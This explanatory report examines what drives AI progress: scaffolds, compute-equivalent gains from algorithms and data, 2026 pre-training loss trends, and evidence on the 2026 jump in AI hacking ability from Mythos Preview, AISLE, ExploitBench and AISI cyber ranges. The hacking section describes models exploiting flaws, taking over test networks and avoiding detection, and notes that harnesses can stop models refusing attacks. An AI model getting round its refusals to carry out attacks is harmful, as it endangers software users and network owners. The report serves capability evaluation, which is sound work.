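Researchers have to remove a shared component to find out what it contributes. Wang and colleagues did this with context management, which summarises the earlier part of a long session to keep it within the model's input limit. They built a scaffold for the purpose and limited the input to about 65,000 tokens to make summaries necessary. Removing context management cut the success rate of Qwen3.6-35B on browser tasks from 44% to 5%, and 67 of 72 sessions exceeded the limit. At the models' normal limits, the five scaffolds in the main study produced summaries in only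 2% to 5% of sessions, so context management could explain little of the variance between them.

Software around the model, called the scaffold, can also have a small effect on average but a large one on a particular model and test. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analyzed about 60,000 safety test results and found that the scaffold's average effect explained only about 0.5% of the variance. Yet changing the scaffold moved one DeepSeek model's score by as much as 47.5 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

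The model's share can also fall to zero even when models differ greatly in ability. Zhang and colleagues studied a benchmark in which agents download trade records over an unreliable connection, remove the duplicates and submit the rest. The original scaffold handled failed downloads, duplicates and submission, and seven models submitted identical data. On the full benchmark, a script with no language model scored 96.8, against 97.5 for the best agents. The researchers then left those steps to the models. In a test with duplicate records, four of the seven still got a perfect result, GPT-4o succeeded in two of five attempts, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B never succeeded.

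## Can gains from compute, algorithms, data and tools be expressed in one unit?

A share of variance depends on which models and scaffolds the researchers tested, so shares from different studies are hard to compare. One alternative is to convert every improvement into training compute. A technique's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement without the technique.

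### How the conversion works

Suppose developers need 10²² operations to train a model to a score of 50% with their old method, and 2 × 10²¹ with a new one. The new method needs a fifth of the compute, so its compute-equivalent gain is 5.

The gain from a new training method can differ with scale, so Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) write it as a function of compute, f(C), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Training with the new method and compute C / f(C) gives the same performance as the old method with compute C. If a score of 60% takes 10²³ operations with the old method and 10²² with the new one, then f(10²³) = 10. The gain could be smaller at a lower scale, for example f(10²²) = 5.

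Scaling laws show when the gain stays constant. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss falls as a / Cᵅ with the old method and as b / Cᵝ with the new one. Setting the two losses equal gives:

f(C) = k × Cᵍ, where g = 1 − α/β

Here k is a constant. If both losses fall at the same rate, g is 0 and the gain is the same at every scale. If α is 0.075 and β is 0.1, g is 0.25, and the gain grows tenfold with every 10,000-fold increase in compute.

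### Tools and prompts measured in compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used the unit to measure gains from techniques that developers add after the initial training. Most of the techniques they surveyed improved performance as much as multiplying the training compute by more than five, and some as much as multiplying it by more than 20. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run.

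| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (calculator, search engine and other tools) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| WebGPT (web browser) | Over 13 on question answering | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Retrieval of similar text | Over 43 on one text-prediction test, less on others | Under 3.3% | Up to 1.1 times |
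| Prompts to think step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| LATS (an agent scaffold) | Over 10 on a programming test | None | 80 times |
| InstructGPT (training to follow instructions) | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

Davidson and colleagues searched published results, rather than running experiments, for cases where a model with a given technique beat a larger model without it. Toolformer, with 6.7 billion parameters, beat the largest GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so they put the gain at more than 20 times. On another set of questions, Toolformer beat only a 66-billion-parameter model trained with seven times its compute, which gives a lower figure.

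These estimates are rougher than "more than" suggests. The definition assumes that the model without the technique was trained as efficiently as possible, but GPT-3 was not. It was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla, so a model without tools that had a better balance of parameters and data might have matched GPT-3 with less compute. The comparison is also between models from different families, so the effect of any difference in training data is counted as part of the gain from tools. Davidson and colleagues say they have little confidence in the individual figures but consider them informative in aggregate. They did not try to measure how the gains change with model size or how gains from different techniques combine.

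Most later estimates cover other techniques. For example, Gundlach and colleagues cite Ho and Berg (2025), who estimate that moving from conventional to reasoning models gives about the same gain as using ten times the pre-training compute, but makes the models substantially more expensive to use.

### Where the unit breaks down

InstructGPT's figure of 3,900 shows how much the unit depends on the test. Suppose a technique adds 8 points to the score on each of two tests. On the first, each tenfold increase in training compute adds 16 points, so the technique is worth about 3 times the compute. On the second, each tenfold increase adds only 2 points, so the technique is worth 10,000 times the compute. A huge figure can therefore mean that the technique is powerful, or that more compute barely helps with that task.

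The gain from some tools cannot be expressed as a finite amount of training, because no amount of training gives a model this morning's news or access to a terminal. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, lists tools, reinforcement learning, long reasoning and image handling among the changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'".

Training compute also leaves out the cost of using the model. LATS needs no further training, but it makes each answer about 80 times as expensive. That extra cost may be trivial for someone who needs one dangerous answer, but a company answering millions of questions might do better to train a larger model.

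The unit works best when a technique changes how fast a model learns something it would learn anyway. Most work on pre-training algorithms is of this kind, and researchers have used the unit to reconstruct a decade of progress in that area.

### Where a 22,000-fold gain came from

Ho and colleagues (2024) analysed hundreds of language models and estimated that pre-training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They also estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. Their method gives only this overall rate and does not identify which algorithms were responsible.

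Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute the model then needed to reach a fixed loss. The components included the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and how the model represents each token's position. Most of the changes altered the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, predicted a total gain of 21.7-fold. An LSTM is an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. When the researchers compared the complete modern transformer with an LSTM, the gain was only 7.9-fold. The improvements partly overlap, so the credit each one gets depends on the order in which they are added. The Shapley value addresses this problem.

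Even with generous allowances for better data, better tokenizers and mixture of experts, the total at this scale came to about 76, nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues therefore trained transformers and LSTMs at several sizes to see whether the gains grow with compute. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extending the two curves to the compute of 2017 gives a gain of about 77. By contrast, scaling up a modern transformer improved it at almost the same rate as scaling up one without the improvements made since 2017.

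Gundlach and colleagues found one other change whose value grows with scale. Developers used to use most of any extra compute to add parameters, but after the work on Chinchilla they increased parameters and training text in equal proportion. The researchers calculated this gain from published scaling laws rather than by experiment. They assumed that developers had followed the old rule, but for many models nobody knows whether this is true.

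Projected to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for the compute of 2023, the gains are:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| More text per parameter | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 times | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. The two changes whose gains grow with scale together give a gain of about 1,309 times, out of a total of 3,360 times, so their share is ln(1,309) / ln(3,360), or 88%. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the estimate by Ho and colleagues. Better data, better tokenizers or many small improvements could explain the gap, as could an error in the slope of the curves.

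### Credit depends on scale and on the baseline

If this reconstruction is right, much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms came from using one old algorithm at a growing scale. The February 2026 essay gives the example of developers who switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then only enlarge their models until 2025. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold in that time, the method of Ho and colleagues would record a tenfold gain from algorithms after 2018, although the developers had found no new ones.

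Small developers therefore gained less from the same discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of better algorithms may have been worth only about a 20-fold increase in compute. Moore's law, the regular improvement in computer chips, would give a 32-fold increase over the same period.

Whether there appears to be any progress can depend on the baseline. If a series of ever larger transformers with mixture of experts is compared with LSTMs, its efficiency grows by about 63% a year. But its efficiency stays at twice that of ordinary transformers, because Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from mixture of experts as constant.

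That constant is disputed. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the benefit of mixture of experts grows with compute. One estimates a benefit of 7 times at 10²² operations, and the other estimates 20 times at only 10²⁰. Replacing the factor of 2 with 7 would raise the reconstructed total from 3,360 to nearly 12,000, and replacing it with 20 would raise the total above the 22,000 it was meant to explain. Either figure would strengthen the claim that most gains depend on scale, but the two estimates differ so much that the total remains uncertain.

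A more basic weakness is how far the results are projected. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters. Training a model of that size on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 10¹⁷ operations, roughly 1/130,000 of the 2023 figure. Lourie and colleagues' forecasts from models of similar size became unreliable for anything more than about eight times larger. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. They acknowledge that few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap.

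The 22,000 estimate is uncertain too. Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill (2025), who argues that newer models are also larger and that correcting for this could cut the estimate about tenfold. That would bring it to around 2,200, below the reconstruction.

The choice of baseline distorts a measured gain more when the methods compared are further apart in time. Davidson suspects that AI companies compare each new model with the previous year's methods, and gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 2026, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, so the gain is a factor of about 3.3. If the company instead tests its 2026 methods at the 2025 scale of 10²⁵ operations, the old methods might need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match them, a factor of 2.5. Growth in compute therefore inflates the result only modestly over one year, but over a decade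 it can account for most of the measured gain.

### Adding data to the comparison

Gundlach and colleagues did not test different training data, because losses on different collections of text are hard to compare. Patel and Han avoided this problem by measuring test scores. They combined model recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The text collections ranged from about 9 billion tokens of web pages linked in upvoted Reddit posts to far larger, more carefully filtered scrapes of the web.

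At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data improved scores as much as using 12 times the compute, and six years of better recipes improved them as much as using 3.7 times the compute. Adding the two effects together explained 88% of the variation in scores, which suggests they were mostly independent.

Patel and Han's findings seem compatible with those of Gundlach and colleagues, who give most of the credit to model design. Patel and Han's comparison starts in 2019, after the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues also find only small gains from later design changes. Together, the results suggest that the switch to transformers produced a large gain, and that data then improved faster than design did.

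The figure of 12 probably overstates how much the largest developers gained from better data. Patel and Han point out that small models have little capacity to spare for low-quality text, while large ones can learn from almost any text, and that strict filtering would leave so little data that a large model would have to train on the same text dozens of times. Forethought cites work in which filtering helps at low compute but stops helping at high compute. The choice of tests may also inflate the figure. Patel and Han used ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, and the newest data collections use classifiers trained to pick text that improves models' performance. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that training data can raise multiple-choice scores by preparing a model for the format.

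The figure of 3.7 may be too low for recipes. Many design changes made larger training runs possible without saving compute, for example by keeping training stable or fitting a model into memory. A measure of efficiency at a fixed small scale does not count this benefit.

The February 2026 essay similarly divides up a reduction in cost rather than compute. A program called nanochat can train a model for $73 that matches GPT-2, which cost about 600 times as much to train in 2019. The essay attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to learning algorithms, 2.5 to engineering for particular hardware and 8 to data. These factors are guesses, and other combinations would also multiply to 600.

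It also warns against counting one improvement twice. Suppose a company uses its chips at 60% of their capacity. It buys more, and utilisation drops to 40% because the chips have to exchange more data. Its engineers then raise utilisation back to 60%. The company might record this as a 1.5-fold gain from algorithms, but an outsider who assumes the usual 60% utilisation for the extra chips has already counted it under compute.

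Distillation also makes the accounts misleading, because a distilled model's recorded compute excludes the compute used to train its teacher. If a model trained with 10²³ operations matches its teacher, trained with 10²⁵, the formula gives a 100-fold gain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts scores from many tests on one scale, therefore excludes distilled models from its efficiency estimate.

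### The fall in pre-training loss in 2026

OpenAI's record of pre-training loss measures its models before any post-training or tools are added. METR, which evaluates AI models, analysed the record, and Cotra and Denain found the sevenfold acceleration since February 2026. Converting that acceleration into a compute-equivalent gain would require knowing the compute used to train each model and the scaling curve of OpenAI's older methods. Outsiders can only estimate the compute and do not have the curve.

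The acceleration may come from a backlog of improvements rather than from OpenAI now finding them seven times faster. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI struggled to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and unused compute in quick succession. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. Averaging the fall from February to November over those two slow years as well gives about 0.06 a year, less than three times the earlier rate.

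The slow period may be partly an artefact of a change in tokenizer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the figures do not correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary splits the same text into fewer tokens, so each token is harder to predict and the loss per token rises, which could hide real progress. Mowshowitz doubts that the overall shape is an artefact, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

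Loss per token also can't be compared directly between developers, because their tokenizers differ. Davidmanheim explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models predict a text equally well, with a total loss of 800, but one tokenizer splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, the losses per token are 0.80 and 0.62. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference.

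### What developers credit, and how well it fits

Pachocki of OpenAI, quoted by Davidmanheim, attributes new capabilities mainly to pre-training, writing that "the main way new surprising capabilities emerge is by progress on compression", meaning better prediction of text. OpenAI's record before 2026 fits this claim poorly. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and concludes that OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

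Other measures show capabilities improving faster when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that several things changed within the same few months: developers used more reinforcement learning, and models began to write out their reasoning and used more computing power per question. One of its four measures, based on a programming test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The test gives a model five attempts and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If so, part of the gain elsewhere depends on tools or more attempts.

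Published models allow a direct estimate of how much progress pre-training loss misses. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, fitted an equation to 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026:

capability = a + b × pre-training loss + c × release date

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, measures capability. At a fixed pre-training loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% (range 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models. The result was nearly the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's choice of code explains its trend.

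The release date reflects everything that changed over those 18 months, including longer reasoning and more training on material similar to the tests, so the full 52% cannot be attributed to reinforcement learning. It is unknown whether the figure holds for the leading closed models.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, is more cautious than Pachocki about what loss can measure. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in December 2026 and calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. According to Lorica, Anthropic warns that a limit on pre-training would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning instead.

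Compute seems to explain less of Anthropic's progress than outsiders assumed. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, said most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations each. Better algorithms, data or post-training must therefore account for much of the progress, but McCandlish's figure does not show how much each contributed.

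OpenAI's loss also broke from its earlier trend in 2026 without a matching break in two indexes of overall capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation, METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Two models with the same loss could then be equally good at short answers but differ widely on long tasks. METR published the hypothesis in a research note that it has reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

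## What caused the 2026 jump in AI hacking ability?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is unusually good at hacking. The company gave it only to selected partners, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software first. Anthropic attributed the new ability to the model itself, but AISLE, a security firm, argued that the software around a model matters more. If AISLE is right, restricting one model does little good, because attackers can build similar software around a cheaper one.

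The dispute covers two skills. Discovery is finding a flaw in a program, and exploit development is turning a known flaw into a working attack (an exploit).

### Anthropic's claim

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), Anthropic says it "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities" and attributes them to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

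The researchers' clearest evidence is a comparison between Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two months earlier. In several hundred attempts to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when the researchers repeated the experiment. In another test, they ran each model once on each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs and graded the worst fault it could cause from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten programs.

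A new scaffold is unlikely to explain the jump, because Carlini and colleagues kept the simple scaffold from their earlier searches for flaws. This scaffold gives the model a program and its source code on an isolated computer, with a short request to find a security flaw. Many copies of the model work on different files, starting with those the model rates as most promising, and a final copy checks the reports.

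These searches used a lot of computing. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost nearly $20,000 and turned up a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could know in advance which run would succeed.

Anthropic's statement that the model was "not explicitly trained" to hack rules out only deliberate training. A developer can also improve a model's hacking unintentionally, by adding code to pre-training or programming tasks to reinforcement learning, so the statement leaves open whether size, data or post-training produced the general improvements. Carlini and colleagues have a good answer to the suspicion that the model had memorised its findings. Nobody had reported these flaws before, so the training data could not have contained descriptions of them, although the model may have learned from published descriptions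 of similar flaws.

### AISLE's case for the surrounding system

AISLE's system for finding and fixing flaws works with models from any developer, so the firm benefits if customers believe that the system matters more than the model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Fort, took two flaws from Anthropic's announcement, extracted the relevant code and asked cheaper models to assess it in a single prompt, without tools.

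All eight models recognised a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that Anthropic had showcased. One of them uses only 3.6 billion parameters for each token and costs $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. Only GPT-OSS-120b recovered the full reasoning behind it, and another model, Qwen3 32B, labelled the OpenBSD code secure.

Fort concludes that security ability is "jagged", meaning it doesn't rise smoothly with model size or price. In another test, of more than 25 models, several small ones correctly judged that some suspicious-looking code was safe, while many larger ones got it wrong. This is evidence against size being the only cause, but the test was a single short example from a well-known collection that the models had probably seen in training.

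After a reader's criticism, Fort also showed six models the FreeBSD code with the flaw fixed. Three still reported a flaw every time. A model that always reports a flaw will pass any test that contains only flawed code, so the eight correct answers are weaker evidence than they first appeared.

In *System Over Model*, Fort next tried to find flaws without anyone choosing which code to check. He built a simple scanner that sends every file in a program through the same steps. A small model writes notes on the file, looks for flaws, and then reviews each finding several times using a text search. The model can't run programs or choose where to look next.

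Three models took part in both of Fort's tests of the FreeBSD flaw, so their results show what changed when the software around them changed:

| Model | Recognised the flaw: isolated code | Recognised the flaw: scanner | Raised no false alarm on fixed code: isolated code | Raised no false alarm on fixed code: scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
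| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

With the scanner, the smallest model stopped raising false alarms on the fixed code and missed the real flaw only once. Some of that improvement may come from the scoring, because the scanner test appears to have counted only reports related to this flaw. The scanner test was also harder, because it used a 1,653-line file instead of one function.

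Fort then ran the scanner on about 35,000 files from the core of FreeBSD, using GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review, and reviewers examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked with help from coding assistants. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed a new bug, and the project's security team began investigating another that had been in the code for about 26 years. Model usage for all the scans and tests cost less than $100. Fort acknowledges that this simple scanner would probably miss many of the flaws that AISLE's full system had found elsewhere.

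### Searching, recognising and exploiting

The main objection to AISLE's first test is that it gave models the relevant code, so they did not have to search for it. Suppose that 10 of 35,000 files contain a serious flaw, and that a model catches 70% of the flaws but wrongly flags 1% of the other files. It would report 7 real flaws and about 350 false ones. If it wrongly flagged half of the other files, it would report about 17,500 false ones, too many to check. Recognising flaws in code that someone has already selected is therefore weak evidence that a model would be useful on a whole system.

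AISLE's scanner partly addresses this objection, since it used a small model to find new bugs in a full system. But reviewers and coding assistants separated the real bugs from the rest, and the firm put its own security expertise into the prompts.

Recognising a flaw is also a different task from exploiting it. Fort asked the cheaper models how they might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and several gave plausible plans, but nobody tested the plans. He accepts that Mythos Preview stands out in its ability to devise working exploits, but he expects that tools would narrow the gap.

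*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of exploit development alone. Its benchmark, ExploitBench, was built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the company Bugcrowd. Each model receives a known browser flaw and the code that fixed it, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. When all the models used the same scaffold, with up to 300 turns, Mythos Preview reached the highest level of control on 21 of 41 flaws, and no other model reached it on any. One other model on the leaderboard reached that level twice, but only in a private scaffold.

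In ExploitGym, a larger set of 898 known flaws, Mythos Preview exploited 157 within two hours each and Opus 4.6 exploited 15, both using the Claude Code scaffold. Anthropic ran these trials itself, and it sent the full ExploitBench records to that benchmark's creators, who verified them. The evidence favours the model over the scaffold as the explanation for the gain in exploit development.

### A weaker model with an attack harness

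*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consulting firm Booz Allen, provides evidence for the other side. It ranks 18 models on a "Cyber Weapon Index", which combines finding flaws with breaking into a defended test network. Each model controlled an attacking computer directly, with no other scaffold. A Claude Mythos model came first with 80 points out of 100 and was the only one to take over the network without being given login details.

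The firm then gave a Claude Sonnet model an attack harness, which is software built around a model to help it hack, and reported that Sonnet "rivaled" Mythos. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) identifies this Sonnet as the model that had ranked 15th, with 13 points. If so, the harness closed nearly all of a large gap between the two models.

Booz Allen describes this result in words, but its ranking covers only models working alone. Comparing the effects of model and harness would also require a score for Mythos in the same harness. If the harness raised Mythos's score just as much, the model would still matter, and if it added nothing, the harness would substitute for the better model.

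Part of the gain may also come from fewer refusals. Booz Allen found that a model may refuse an attack in one setting but carry it out in another with different tools or framing. A harness that prevents refusals raises a model's score without adding any skill. Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells security services and recommends much more investment in AI for attack and defence in its report. It has since published an addendum with newer models that revises some of the rankings.

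The report also contains evidence against AISLE's view that recognising flaws is now a common ability. Models from many developers found a flaw that the testers had planted in a small program. But only Anthropic's most advanced models identified a real, previously unseen flaw in a large software library, which nine other leading models missed. Only Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, understood that flaw well enough to exploit it.

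### Epoch AI's review

The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month as Mythos Preview, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

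Some critics argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI attributes much of this disagreement to testers using different versions of the model. Some used an early checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version. Several of the tests were also too easy to show a difference between the two companies' models.

The gain in discovery is much less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws reported was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it, or 3.6 times as high, in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free model use to the search, so spending rose as the model improved. If the number of flaws found grows in proportion to spending, the organisations would have found just as many with the old model by spending 3.6 times as much.

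One of the hardest tests of finding flaws was curl, a widely used program for transferring data that several AI tools had already checked. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. But Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged the model to be as good as elite human researchers. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

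The two skills are connected because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. A model that is better at exploiting flaws can better filter out its own false alarms. AISLE's scanner also reduces false alarms, through repeated review, so better software can provide some of the same benefit as a better model.

### Tests in a fixed network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) comes closest to holding the environment constant, because it runs different models on the same simulated company networks, called cyber ranges. In one range, The Last Ones, a model has to complete 32 steps to get from first entry to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

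AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Both models could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The network had no active defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so the result applies only to weakly defended networks.

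A larger token budget can be mistaken for an improvement in the model. AISI found that models were still making progress at 100 million tokens, and expects them to get further with larger budgets. It had run some older models only up to 10 million tokens, so comparing those results with the final scores of newer models would attribute to the models gains that came partly from longer runs.

Estimates of the pace of progress also depend on the token budget. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of security tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. The estimate was based on a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and it probably understates the abilities of models that make good use of longer runs.

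The cost of using the same number of tokens varies widely between models. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, although repetition helps little if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

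GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro are open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind leading closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The comparison does not yet cover Mythos Preview's jump, because GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks and Opus 4.5 on the ranges. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The lag shows that other developers can reproduce such abilities fairly quickly, but not whether they do so through more compute, better data or distillation from a stronger model.

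### GPT-6 Astra and Zero Energy

In December 2026 the institute published results from a harder range called Zero Energy. The institute had built a route into its earlier ranges for models to find, but it built none into Zero Energy, which also followed many standard defensive practices. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) counts 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra. A technical fault cut short a further GPT-6 Astra run.

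Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with any true success rate above about 78%, so the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is very unlikely to be due to chance. Refusals are also unlikely to explain it, because OpenAI's usual safeguards were off for all three models. The institute notes, however, that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was therefore faster and cheaper to run, an improvement that success rates don't measure.

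An error in the set-up gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no login details, but they started much like an attacker who had already got into the network. The network had automatic protection but no security team watching it. These conditions limit what the results show about real companies. They affect the comparison between models less, since all three worked in the same network, but the error could still have widened the gap if only the stronger models found the extra access.

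Both Astra models also built or repaired their own tools during the attack, which the institute had not seen in its earlier ranges. A model that can write the tools it lacks depends less on what its scaffold provides, and it is harder to tell whether such a success came from the model or its tools.

The gap is much smaller on short tasks. Irregular, which tests AI models for security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had a 100% success rate on attacks against simulated networks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates were 100% and 85% for finding and exploiting flaws, and 52% and 51% for avoiding detection. Modest gains like these can decide whether a model completes a long attack, because it has to succeed at many steps. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with the Zero Energy result,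 but the two organisations used different targets, and the extra access may have made Zero Energy easier.

### What each test varied

| Test | Varied | Held fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox exploits | Model | Task | 2 for Opus 4.6, 181 for Mythos Preview |
| AISLE's isolated code | Model | Code and prompt | 8 of 8 models recognised one flaw, 1 of 8 fully explained another |
| AISLE's scanner, FreeBSD flaw | Model | Scanner and file | 6 of 6 models recognised the flaw at least once in three runs |
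| ExploitBench | Model | Flaws, scaffold and turn limit | 21 of 41 for Mythos Preview, 0 for all others in that scaffold |
| Cyber Weapon Index | Model | Network, no added scaffold | 80 points for Mythos, 13 for Claude Sonnet 5 |
| Attack harness | Scaffold and tools | Model | Claude Sonnet "rivaled" Mythos |
| The Last Ones | Model | Network and token budget | 22 steps on average for Mythos Preview, 16 for Opus 4.6 |
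| Zero Energy | Model | Network, safeguards off | All completed runs for both Astra models, none for GPT-5.6 Sol |

Seven of these eight tests compare models under equal conditions. The models differ widely in how well they exploit flaws or attack networks, and less in how well they recognise flaws. The attack harness row is the only one where the testers changed the software and kept the same model. AISLE's full scan of FreeBSD, which is not in the table, showed that a cheap model can find new flaws when run with suitable software. The new models probably account for most of the measured jump in exploit development and long attacks, while software and spending account for an unknown and possibly large part of the rise in discovered flaws.

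### Unknown sizes and training data

"The model" combines several possible causes, because size, training data and post-training all change together in every comparison between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, or between Astra and Sol. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published enough about these models for outsiders to separate the effects. Anthropic's chief architect has said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations, but Mythos Preview may not be one of them. Sol is OpenAI's cheaper line, as Thesis9 notes, so GPT-5.6 Sol may differ from the Astra models in size as well as generation.

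The later version of Mythos Preview was probably stronger than the earlier one because of further training rather than extra parameters, since checkpoints of one model normally have the same number of parameters. That training could have involved more text, better data or more reinforcement learning. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier one. With so few runs, two equally good models would show a gap that large more than a third of the time. But the newer version also completed a second range, which simulates an industrial control system and which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

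Familiarity with published flaws may explain some of the scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model may have seen descriptions of the older flaws during training, or the newer flaws may be harder to exploit. Researchers would have to compare old and new flaws of similar difficulty to find out.

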